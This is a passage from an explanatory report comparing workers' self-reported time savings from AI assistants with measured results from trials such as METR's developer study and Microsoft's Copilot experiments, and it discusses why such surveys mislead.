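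**METR's study included only 16 developers.** It randomised 246 tasks instead of people, so each developer worked both with and without AI. METR estimated that three-quarters of them were slower with AI. The lower end of the published interval was a slowdown of only 2%, and a method that allows for the luck of which developers took part gave a somewhat wider interval. It would therefore not be very surprising if the true effect on such developers had been close to zero. Even then, developers who thought AI had saved them 20% of their time would have been wrong by about 20 points. But 16 people are too few to show how large the gap between perceived and actual savings is among programmers in general, let alone among civil servants.

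The developers were unusually expert, which Becker and colleagues list among five likely causes of the slowdown. The others are the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, the unwritten knowledge it lacked, and the developers' own optimism, which may have led them to keep using a tool that slowed them down. Developers lost more time on the kinds of task they already knew well. One who had never used a particular feature of his version-control software thought that AI had saved him three hours on it. Another, who maintained a very specialised part of his project, said there was "no way" the AI could do better than he could. The slowdown therefore may not apply to beginners or to new projects.

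Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and Simon Willison, a programmer, suspected in a blog post that the trial had mostly captured a steep learning curve. He noted that the one developer then known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had been faster with AI. A second developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and counting him among the experienced users cuts their estimated speedup from about 25% to about zero.

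METR also found a similar slowdown when it excluded up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks each developer did, and it found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied to Willison that earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more practice than these developers. He accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, which the trial couldn't test. He added that such skills are hard to test because heavy users may get worse at working without AI, which would make AI look more helpful even if it hadn't improved.

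Inexperience might have slowed the developers down, but it doesn't explain why they thought they were fast, except that newcomers may be worse judges of a tool than people who have used it for years.

The objection that bears most directly on the gap is that developers may have done more with AI. A developer might use it to add extra tests or tidy up nearby code, spend longer on the task, and still say truthfully that the whole job would have taken much longer by hand. When they could use AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the task's forecast length, but chance could easily have produced a difference that large in this sample, and longer code isn't always better. If this explanation were right, developers who said AI had expanded their tasks should also have been slowed down more than the others, but they were slowed down less. Still, part of the 39 points may reflect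 extra work that the clock recorded only as added time.

The AI tested is out of date, as most of the tasks date from February and March 2025. Becker and colleagues wrote that faster or more reliable AI could well speed up the same developers on the same projects, and that their results were not evidence against this. AI has improved so quickly since then that the 19% figure is not a reliable guide to the effect of current tools.

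### What the developers judged correctly

The developers misjudged the average effect of AI, but they could generally tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of task times had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times for tasks done without AI and 0.64 for tasks done with it, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none.

The developers could also tell, to some extent, where AI would help. METR divided the tasks into three groups by how much time the developers had expected AI to save. The slowdown was smaller on tasks where they had expected to save more time, and it disappeared where they had expected to save at least a third. The groups are small, so this is suggestive at best. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a pilot survey might help identify which tasks to try first, even if its estimates of time saved are badly wrong.

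### Other comparisons of beliefs and measurements

Two experiments on short everyday tasks found people similarly optimistic about AI. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues gave 1,237 US adults 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists, finding spelling mistakes or summarising an article. One group of 401 only forecast how long the tasks would take. A hidden timer ran while the other 836 did them, either alone or with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a chat window.

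The forecasters expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task. AI made no overall difference to the measured time, though it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. On a logic puzzle, people expected to save more than two minutes, but using the chat window added nearly two minutes, apparently because users had to work through a wordy and confusing answer.

The forecasts of time without AI were only 2.5 seconds from the average, but the forecasts of time with AI were nearly a minute too short. People know from long experience how long they take to summarise an article. They misjudged the time with the assistant, although the unobserved time without it seems the natural place to look for mistakes in a pilot. If workplaces are similar, correcting a pilot's figure would require timing the work done with AI as well as knowing how long tasks used to take.

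The experiment tests pilot surveys only indirectly, because the forecasts and timings came from different people, and the forecasters were guessing about tasks they had not done, whereas pilot participants have used the tool for weeks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) provides some evidence on whether using AI corrects the mistake. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds on cognitively simple tasks. It saved 7.5 seconds, and that saving was small enough to be chance. Those who had just done a task with AI believed more strongly than others that AI was faster. The METR developers' estimate also barely moved, which suggests that experience with a tool may do little to correct an inflated estimate, at least over a few weeks.

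By contrast, opinions and measurements largely agreed in a trial of an AI design tool. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, randomly gave half of 50 product designers and half of 50 product managers access to Figma Make, which turns written instructions into working designs. Everyone tried the same three changes to a mock social media app. Moderators stopped the timer only when the result matched a reference picture. Among people who finished, those with the tool took about 20% less time.

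Nobody had to estimate minutes saved. Everyone, with the tool or without it, rated each task from 1 (very hard) to 7 (very easy), and the ratings largely followed the clock:

| Task | Time saved with the tool (min:sec) | Higher rating for ease |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the app to dark mode | 0:56 (could be chance) | 0.18 (could be chance) |
| Adding an item to a menu | 2:52 | 1.18 |
| Building a pop-up for comments | 11:21 | 0.92 |

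The product managers, who used Figma less in their normal work, saved almost 23 minutes over the three tasks and rated them more than a point easier. The designers' ratings hardly changed, although the tool cut the time they took to build the pop-up by nearly eight minutes, or about a quarter. This is the closest any of these studies comes to people underestimating a gain, but it isn't quite the same, because a task can take less time without feeling easier.

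The ratings may have agreed so well with the measured times because each person described only the task she had just done, leaving the researchers to compare people who had the tool with people who didn't. A government pilot would gain the same advantage by asking the same questions of staff who don't have the tool.

All four authors work for Figma, which makes the tool, although an outside research firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. The 20% is also based only on people who finished. Product managers were 38 percentage points more likely to finish the pop-up with the tool, so some of the weaker ones probably finished only because they had it. Their slow times would raise the average time with the tool, so the trial may have understated its benefit.

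Several software studies compare surveys with logs, and the two mostly agree on the direction of change. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the programmers surveyed said that AI tools had raised their productivity. In the logs, AI users typed 587 more characters each month than the month before, compared with 75 more for non-users. This supports some gain but can't confirm its size, because no one knows how many more characters a programmer should type when productivity rises by 10%. More typing may even be a bad sign if the extra code is padding.

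*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on writing software with AI, describes two more cases. Engineers at Anthropic reported large gains, and the number of code changes completed per engineer per day also rose. In the 2025 DORA survey of software professionals, most felt that AI had made them more productive, but activity logs showed a steep rise in the time it took to review their code. Both can be true, since programmers' answers about their own work leave out the time colleagues spend checking it.

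The table sets the studies side by side.

| Study | Published | Task | Reported or expected gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 2025 | Programming in familiar projects | 20% less time, estimated afterwards | 19% more time |
| Yu and colleagues | 2026 | 24 short everyday tasks | 68.5 seconds saved, forecast by other people | No overall difference |
| *The efficiency-gain illusion* | 2026 | Simple cognitive tasks | 55.7 seconds saved, expected | 7.5 seconds saved (could be chance) |
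| Stewart and colleagues | 2026 | Three design changes | Tasks rated 0.76 points easier out of 7 | About 20% less time |
| *Evolving with AI* | 2026 | Everyday programming | 82.3% said productivity had risen | Typing grew faster among AI users |

### How little evidence there is

Only the METR trial compares workers' estimates of how much time AI saved on their jobs with the measured effect on the same jobs. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about AI in early 2026, it knew of no other study that had both survey and field-experiment results for the same people and the same measure.

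There may well be studies outside software that compare workers' estimates with measured times. Trials of AI note-taking for doctors are a promising place to look, because electronic health records can log how long a doctor spends on each note, and researchers can ask the doctor how much time she thinks she has saved. Such a trial would also be closer to a government pilot than a software study is, since much of the work is turning a conversation into a written record.

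Reviews of many studies are consistent with the METR trial but can't replace a direct comparison. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of AI coding assistants, found the strongest positive results in studies that relied on developers' perceptions, and substantially more neutral and negative results in objective measurements. Part of the difference may come from the survey questions. If the only question is whether people agree that a tool makes them faster, someone it slows down can disagree but can't report the slowdown.

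Another part of the gap between surveys and experiments may come from their dates. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. A 2026 survey that reports bigger gains than a 2023 experiment may therefore be partly right. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) calls for more studies that combine people's perceptions with usage or performance data. Collecting both from the same people at the same time would remove this problem.

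Until more studies check workers' estimates against measured times, nobody can calculate a general correction for self-reported gains. The METR gap won't serve as one. Subtracting 39 percentage points from the UK figure of 26 minutes, or about 6% of a working day, would mean that each official lost a third of the day, or almost two and a half hours, by using Copilot. That is absurd for a tool that staff in the trade department used about once a day. Scaling the 26 minutes by the ratio of the METR developers' measured result to their estimate doesn't work either. The developers thought they had worked faster but had actually slowed down, so the ratio is negative and would turn every reported saving into a loss.

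## Why do people misjudge the time a tool saves them?

A worker who reports a saving has subtracted one duration from another, and she may have misjudged both. Suppose her guess at the time without the tool is off by $e_0$, and her memory of the time with it is off by $e_1$. If the true saving is $s$, she reports

$$\big(T(0) + e_0\big) - \big(T(1) + e_1\big) = s + (e_0 - e_1).$$

An official exaggerates the time a tool saves her if she overestimates how long the work would have taken by hand or underestimates how long it took with the tool. Small mistakes matter because the saving is usually much smaller than either duration. Suppose a report takes 100 minutes by hand and 90 with the tool. If she guesses 105 and 85, each guess is within 6%, but she reports a saving of 20 minutes instead of 10. If she had guessed five minutes too many both times, her mistakes would have cancelled out.

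Researchers have proposed several reasons why the mistakes in people's estimates might not cancel out, but they have tested only some of these explanations on people using AI.

### Misjudging how long the work takes

On average, people forecast well how long short everyday tasks will take them without AI, but they err in opposite directions on different kinds of task. Yu and colleagues found that people overestimated the time they would need to write or rewrite text by about 24 seconds, and underestimated the time they would need to process information by about 29 seconds. If officials also overestimate their writing time, they will exaggerate how much time an assistant saves them on drafts. But these tasks took less than five minutes, and people may misjudge the time for a two-day briefing differently.

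People may also forget how long their work took without AI. In interviews for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), system administrators, who keep an organisation's computers running, had begun to judge even their manual work by how fast they worked with AI. One was frustrated by spending a full day on a task that took 15 to 30 minutes with AI. Someone in that position might exaggerate how slow manual work is, or might get used to the faster pace and stop noticing the time saved. The interviews don't show which is more common.

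There is better evidence that people underestimate how long a task takes *with* the tool. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people expected a task to take 43.3 seconds with AI, and it took 86.2. Writing the requests alone took 48.7 seconds, longer than people had expected the whole task to take, and reading and using the answers took another 37.6. Little of this time was spent waiting, since the model took only about three seconds to respond in Yu and colleagues' very similar experiment. People seem to have thought of the model's quick reply and left out most of their own work.

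Both experiments used a 2024 chatbot, and people had to type or paste in whatever they wanted it to work on. They should have less to explain to an assistant that already has access to the document. But checking may take longer on real work than on these tasks, because an error in a briefing matters more than an error in a list of Olympic medallists.

### Does easier work feel faster?

AI may also make work feel shorter by making it easier. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, AI did not change how long people took overall, but it lowered their ratings of mental effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. It clearly reduced effort on 15 of the 24 tasks, but time on only three. The researchers suggest that people mistake the drop in effort for a drop in time. They also found that people who disliked hard thinking expected AI to save more time, which fits this explanation.

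For now, the idea that less effort feels like less time is a plausible conjecture. The experiment didn't test it directly, because the people who did the tasks never estimated how long they had taken. The results of *The efficiency-gain illusion* also complicate it. Participants correctly predicted how much effort they would need with AI, but they expected unaided work to be harder than it was. If they had simply judged time by effort, they should also have clearly overestimated how long unaided work would take, and they didn't.

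### Memory, agreement and the wish to keep the tool

An official may remember the afternoon Copilot turned a long meeting into a page of notes, and forget a dozen emails on which it made no difference. Surveys generally capture routine behaviour poorly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) explains that people find it especially hard to recall things they do often as part of their daily lives.

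People also seem to be unaware of how readily they use AI for trivial tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, but a separate group that was free to choose used it for 47%. On five very simple tasks, an average of 2.3% of the first group expected to use AI, but between 21% and 54% of the second group did. AI saved no time on such tasks and sometimes added a few seconds, so people who forget these uses leave some small losses out of their estimates. But people can forget small savings just as easily, and the experiment compared predictions with behaviour and did not test memory.

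We can't settle the matter from the survey answers either. According to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average. About half reported a change close to zero, while a small group reported savings of more than 20%. That small group might have overestimated their savings because they remembered vivid successes too well, or the tool might really help a few people a great deal.

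The wording of a question can also influence the answer. "How much time does Copilot save you?" implies that it saves some, and survey respondents tend to accept such assumptions. If nobody keeps records, they have little else to base an answer on. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 software practitioners in 38 countries and found that most teams had no objective measure of productivity or quality.

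People may also expect more of AI than of other kinds of help. The forecasters in Yu and colleagues' study expected AI to save them about four times as much time per task as a highly intelligent human helper would. People with such high expectations may report that AI saved them time without having noticed any saving.

Still, people who like a tool can report that it saves them little time. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% of the 2,898 engineers surveyed were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but around 60% reported saving less than an hour. A few of the workers in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* said AI had increased their working time. At least some people will report a small saving or a loss if the survey form includes those options.

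Staff who like a tool also have a reason to report a large saving, because their employer may use the survey to decide whether to renew the licences. *Work from Home & Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2022) raised the same concern about surveys of home working, warning that employees who enjoy it and hope to continue may bias their answers. In a University of Essex (2021) announcement of an earlier version of the research, two of the economists said that some people may overstate their productivity because they worry about their careers. The same worry could make AI users *understate* their savings, if they think they will lose their jobs by reporting a large one. The research did not measure how much self-interest changes the answers.

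### Nine hours saved on a dashboard nobody needed

A worker can correctly judge how long a task takes with and without AI and still report a misleading saving, because AI changes which tasks she does. Suppose an analyst uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour, and building it by hand would have taken 10 hours. If a survey asks how much time AI saved her, she can truthfully answer nine hours. But without AI, nobody would have built the dashboard, and she would have spent that hour on something else. AI therefore hasn't freed nine hours in her week.

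The gain depends on what the dashboard is worth. Nobody thought it worth 10 hours of her time, or she would have built it by hand. She did choose to spend an hour on it, so she presumably thought it worth at least that. The gain is therefore somewhere between zero and nine hours. If the dashboard is worth as much as two hours of her usual work, she has gained one hour. (The UK trade department's corrected diaries, which gave no value to extra tasks, would have recorded a loss of one hour.)

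METR (2026) turned this reasoning into a general rule. It uses *uplift* for the factor by which AI raises productivity, *old tasks* for those people did before they had AI, and *new tasks* for those they choose once they have it:

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}.$$

Measuring uplift on old tasks understates the benefit of AI because it leaves out what people gain by switching to work that AI has made quicker. But measuring it on new tasks overstates the benefit, because it counts all the time the work would have taken by hand, even though nobody would have done it that way.

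METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours changing code. Each document or code change takes an hour, so she completes four of each. If AI halves the time for a code change and she divides her day the same way, she completes four documents and eight code changes. Her old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 8/6, or 33%. Her new workload would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The increase in the value of her work lies somewhere between the two, depending on how useful the extra code changes are. METR illustrates this by measuring value as the square root of the product of documents and code changes, so extra code changes add less value if she doesn't also write more documents.

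| Time for one code change | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 1 hour to 30 minutes | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Falls from 5 hours to 1 hour | 67% | 124% | 200% |

The estimates move further apart as AI gets better at some tasks than at others. A vague question about time saved may therefore have done little harm when assistants mostly tidied emails, but it could be badly misleading once they can build whole applications. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it take so little effort.

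The rule assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly. METR acknowledges that the order could reverse if they don't. Someone who wrongly believes that AI makes her faster may shift her time to tasks where it slows her down.

### How METR's 2026 survey separated speed from value

METR then tried asking workers about speed and value separately. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. One question was about speed, meaning how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three others were about value:

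- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The median answer for speed was 3x, and the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. For someone who works 40 hours a week, 3x means that the week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, a saving of 80 hours. The value answers imply that equally valuable work would have taken 56 to 80 hours, a saving of 16 to 40. A department that scaled up the speed answer would therefore claim to save at least twice as many hours as one that scaled up a value answer from the same staff.

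The gap is in the direction METR had predicted, and METR was surprised that it wasn't larger. It gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the academic's speed uplift for the week is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9,$$

although the website may add very little to the academic's research.

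People still have to guess when they are asked about value. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that she would have produced about half the value without it, but the answers to those two questions differed noticeably. METR also examined the seven people who had reported gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two more, thought that one had AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, and couldn't judge the other two. Even for the person with the impressive agents, METR suspected that AI had increased the speed or amount of work more than its value.

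METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about METR's early-2025 trial, in which programmers had badly overestimated AI's benefit, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this knowledge made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. If METR is right, telling staff about past overestimates before they answer might make a pilot survey more accurate, though it could also just lower the answers.

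Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. The response rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. METR paid about 70% of the participants, an average of $200 each. The survey is therefore poor evidence of how much AI helps technical workers in general. The difference between participants' answers about speed and about value is more trustworthy, because the same people answered both.

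METR still thinks surveys are worth running because they are cheap, cover many kinds of work, and let researchers ask about things that are very hard to measure otherwise. Randomised trials are expensive and may become more so as the tasks done without AI take increasingly longer than those done with it. METR recommends carefully defining the quantity being measured and asking managers or productivity researchers about the gains of employees around them, instead of relying on workers' estimates of their own gains. It considers the averages in its survey plausible, but suspects that some respondents would have given lower answers if they had thought longer about the questions.

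### Phones, diaries and working hours

People misjudged how they spent their time long before they had AI assistants. Parry and colleagues combined studies that compared people's reports of their phone, internet and other media use with automatic logs. Across 66 comparisons covering about 52,000 people, the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, so differences in logged use accounted for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in reported use.

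The errors had no consistent direction. In 49 comparisons between average reported use and average logged use, the reported average was too high in 23, too low in 23, and within 5% of the logs in only three. Overall, people reported 1.21 times as much use as the logs showed, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 1.54, so the evidence doesn't establish that people generally overestimate. Averaging over a large sample doesn't reliably remove these errors. Individual errors tend to cancel out if people are equally likely to guess too high or too low, but most of these group averages were still wrong.

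Some individual studies did find overestimates. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students reported an average of 146 minutes of social media a day, while the logs showed 102. In *Likes and impulsivity*, 71% of participants overestimated their phone use, 17% underestimated it, and 12% picked the right range. People may report more accurately when asked about a recent period. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, 495 adolescents gave reports of their social media use that roughly matched the logs when asked just after three weeks of logging, but their reports for the past year differed from the logs.

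Economists have had a similar argument about working hours. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) reported that people overestimate their weekly hours by 5 to 10% compared with time diaries, in which they list what they did each day. Frazis and Stewart (2014) tried to reproduce the American results in *Is the workweek really overestimated?* and found signs of serious errors, including a set of averages that was possible only if the sample contained a negative number of men.

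In Frazis and Stewart's analysis, the size and direction of the error depended on the question. When people reported their *usual* weekly hours in the American Time Use Survey, their answers averaged 3.7 hours more than the diaries. Answers to the same question in another government survey averaged 2.0 hours more than the diaries. When people reported the hours they *actually* worked in a particular week, their answers averaged 0.9 hours less than diaries from comparable weeks. The error may also vary with education. According to IZA World of Labor's *The importance and challenges of measuring work hours*, some American research found that college graduates tend to overestimate their hours, while people with only a high school education slightly underestimate theirs.

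The UK Copilot survey's question about an average day resembles the question about usual hours. The reported saving of 26 minutes a day comes to about 2.2 hours a week, so an error of 3.7 hours a week would be larger than the saving itself. But someone who overestimates every duration by 10% overestimates the saving by only 10%. The studies of phones and working hours show that people often report durations inaccurately, but they can't show how much the errors cancel when people subtract one duration from another.

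### Working from home

Remote work is a closer parallel, because employees liked it and many wanted to keep it, and researchers studied whether it made them more productive. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a six-month randomised trial with 1,612 staff at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Employees with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home two days a week, and the others came into the office every day. The researchers found no effect on performance reviews or promotions over two years, or on how much code engineers wrote.

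Before the trial, employees expected hybrid work to change their productivity by −0.1% on average, and afterwards they estimated the effect at +1.5%. Managers' estimates rose from −2.6% to +1.0%. These estimates were close to the measured result, since a gain of 1.5% could easily be too small to show up in a performance review. The question offered the same range of negative answers as positive ones, which may have made the estimates more accurate.

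The employees who stayed in the office raised their estimates by about as much as those who worked from home. People can therefore become more positive about a new way of working just by seeing colleagues do it. In an AI pilot, enthusiasm might likewise spread around an office without reflecting each person's own experience.

Gibbs and colleagues found a much less favourable result for full-time home working. They used company records for more than 10,000 skilled staff at HCL Technologies, an Indian IT company that sent everyone home in March 2020. Software recorded how long people actively worked, and managers tracked whether they met their monthly goals. Output fell slightly while hours rose, so output per hour fell by 8 to 19%. Staff spent more time in meetings and had less uninterrupted time to work.

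The researchers didn't ask these employees how productive they felt, so the records can't measure a perception gap, but they do show how one could arise. An employee who works until eight in the evening to finish her usual amount of work can truthfully say that she gets as much done at home, although her output per hour has fallen. Gibbs and colleagues cite surveys in which people said they were about as productive at home as in the office, or more so. An AI survey can mislead in the same way if staff report how much they finished and officials treat the answers as a measure of output per hour.

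But company records have also shown productivity gains from remote work. Gibbs and colleagues cite earlier research in which productivity rose among home-working staff at a Chinese call centre, and by 4.4% among US patent examiners who could work from anywhere. The effect of remote work seems to depend heavily on the job, especially on how much people need to coordinate with colleagues. *A systematic review of the research on telework and organizational economic performance* (Mutiganda, Wiitavaara and colleagues, 2022) concluded that teleworkers reported better performance than office workers, and that telework was also associated with better organisational performance. However, 33 of the 55 studies it identified looked at employees' perceived performance, while only 16 used objective indicators of organisational performance.

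### What workers can report well

Workers are much better at judging how a tool affects their experience of work than how much time it saves them. Mental effort is a feeling, so researchers have to ask about it, and a tool that makes a tedious job less tiring does some good even if the job takes just as long. Researchers also have to ask about many accessibility benefits. For example, only the official with a hearing disability could tell them that Copilot's meeting notes let her relax.

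Reported satisfaction can also predict what people do. At Trip.com, employees who could work from home rated their work satisfaction 8.19 out of 10, compared with 7.84 in the other group. During the trial, 4.8% of them left the company, compared with 7.2% of the others. An employer has good reason to care about retention even if productivity doesn't change.

Staff can also help identify which tasks suit a tool. METR's programmers did this to some extent, even though they misjudged the tool's average effect. In *Beyond the Commit*, one engineer complained that Copilot worked less well with the programming language C#, and another that it kept returning the same wrong answer when asked to fix a mistake. A manager could use comments like these to decide which teams should try the tool next and what to test before buying more licences.

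## How large are the gains when work is measured, and can measurements mislead too?

In two of the best-known studies of AI in real jobs, customer support agents solved 15% more problems an hour, and programmers completed about 26% more tasks a week. Both studies tested tools much weaker than those of 2026. The figures come from employers' records rather than workers' estimates of the time saved, but records can still understate or overstate the effect of AI.

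### Problems solved per hour

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most agents worked in the Philippines. An assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, about two years before ChatGPT came out.

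Agents got the assistant at different times because the company had a limited budget and could train only a few at once. The researchers compared the change in each agent's output with the change among colleagues who didn't have the assistant yet. The assistant helped agents resolve 0.30 more problems an hour, up from an average of 1.97. Their chats were 3.7 minutes shorter, and they handled more chats at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed, so agents don't seem to have gained speed by rushing people.

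The estimated gain depended heavily on the comparison. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, 47% more than the 1.7 resolved by agents who never got it. But managers had chosen who got it, and the chosen agents were resolving 2.0 an hour before they had it. Comparing agents with their own earlier records, and allowing for their growing experience, reduced the estimate to 15%.

Even this estimate could be biased, because managers chose which agents got the assistant. But the company had randomly chosen agents for a small pilot in August 2020, and the 22 who got the assistant gained about as much as agents who got it later. Another check used each team's start date instead of each agent's and found a 28% gain.

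The gains also varied widely with skill. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth handled slightly more chats an hour but resolved no more problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) shows a similar pattern at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, where the average customer rating of the weakest fifth of agents rose from 2.18 to 2.98 with AI, while that of the strongest fifth slipped from 4.01 to 3.85. Some of that may have happened without AI, because people who rank last after a bad spell tend to improve anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this effect in their own data and found no strong sign of it.

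### Three software trials

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines randomised trials at three companies, with 4,867 software developers. The companies randomly chose who could use GitHub Copilot, or who could use it first. In 2022 and 2023, Copilot worked mainly as an autocomplete for code. The researchers counted pull requests, which are code changes submitted for review. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

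| Company | Trial | Change in weekly pull requests among users | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| An electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| All three combined | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

The combined result is good evidence of a gain but estimates its size poorly. Even with thousands of developers, the trials were imprecise, because developers often submit nothing in a given week and many never tried the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. By the time reminders had raised that to over 40%, developers in the control group were asking for it too, and Microsoft ended the trial early.

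The 26% is also an estimate for people who used Copilot, whereas a department pays for everyone with a licence. The researchers obtained it by dividing the effect of *offering* the tool by the extra share of people who used it because of the offer:

$$\text{effect on users} = \frac{\text{average with offer} - \text{average without}}{\text{share using with offer} - \text{share using without}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group offered the tool completes 10% more tasks, but only 40% of the group uses it and nobody outside the group does. The effect on users is then 10 ÷ 0.4, or 25%. A department that bought licences for everyone would gain only 10% until more people used them.

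Cui and colleagues got quite different results when they compared developers before and after they adopted Copilot, without relying on the random assignment. The combined gain was only 6%, while the gain at Accenture was 53%, against 18% from the randomised comparison. Records without a good comparison group can therefore overstate or understate gains.

Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. The remaining data pointed to a 39% fall in pull requests, with a very large margin of error. Including this experiment lowers the combined gain to 21%. The researchers reported this, but a company could easily leave a failed trial unpublished.

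The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code, but at Accenture the share of attempts to compile code that succeeded fell by about 17%.

### Twelve minutes of email, or more than an hour?

The most relevant trial for governments tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that UK civil servants used in late 2024. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which covered 7,137 workers at 66 large organisations between September 2023 and October 2024. Each organisation recruited workers and randomly gave licences to some of them. For six months, Microsoft's software recorded how both groups used email, documents and meetings. Microsoft ran the trial, and its researchers wrote most of the report.

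People with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 11%. But *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the first write-up, covering 56 of the organisations, had put the saving at only 12 minutes a week. It counted the time people spent reading each message, which came to 2.8 hours a week without Copilot. The later version, which found the 1.3-hour saving, counted time in *sessions* in Outlook, Microsoft's email program, which came to 11.7 hours. A session continued as long as the user opened another email within 15 minutes.

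Someone who glanced at a message every ten minutes while writing a report could therefore appear to be doing email all morning. With Copilot, people grouped their email into fewer sessions, which would reduce session time by more than it reduced the work of reading and replying. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but the drop in session time would overstate how much time was freed.

Spread over five working days, the email saving per licence is about 2.5 minutes a day by one measure and about 15 by the other. The UK survey implied a saving of between 9 and 21 minutes a day per licence across all tasks. Email could explain only a small part of that saving by the first measure, but most of it by the second. Measured records from a large randomised trial therefore can't show whether the UK figure was too high.

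The later report gives a saving of 3.6 hours a week for regular users, who used Copilot in at least half the weeks. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation divides the whole effect by the share of people who became regular users, which assumes that occasional users saved nothing.

The first write-up also found that people who used Copilot regularly completed Word documents 12% faster. This was calendar time, from starting a document to making most of the edits, so a document could be finished sooner without anyone spending less time working on it. In the later report, the effect on documents in general was too small to distinguish from chance, and it was clear only for documents with several authors.

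Time in meetings didn't fall, even though people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that shortening meetings takes agreement among coworkers, most of whom had no Copilot licence. People may also have benefited without spending less time in meetings. Someone who no longer has to take notes can contribute more to a one-hour meeting, but Microsoft's records would still show one hour.

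### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have mostly given people set tasks and graded the results. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina between September and November 2025. Each received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply explaining the problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model.

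AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) among less educated participants and by 0.83 among more educated ones, so the gap between the two groups shrank by three-quarters. If scores follow a bell curve, the average less educated participant with AI would have outscored about 89% of less educated participants without it. When everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI, those who had used it earlier did no worse than the others.

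A question about minutes saved would miss most of this benefit, because people produced better work. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 673 German IT apprentices in which randomly assigned access to AI raised performance on tasks beyond their training by 26 to 31 percentage points. The question would miss even more of this gain, because anyone who couldn't have done a task without AI has no unaided time to compare with.

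Measuring only speed can also make AI look too good. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 employees of a multinational industrial company did three tasks with or without AI. They were faster with AI on all three. The quality of their work was also better with AI when they had to organise knowledge or create something new, but worse when they had to acquire knowledge.

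### Why the laboratory figure is usually larger

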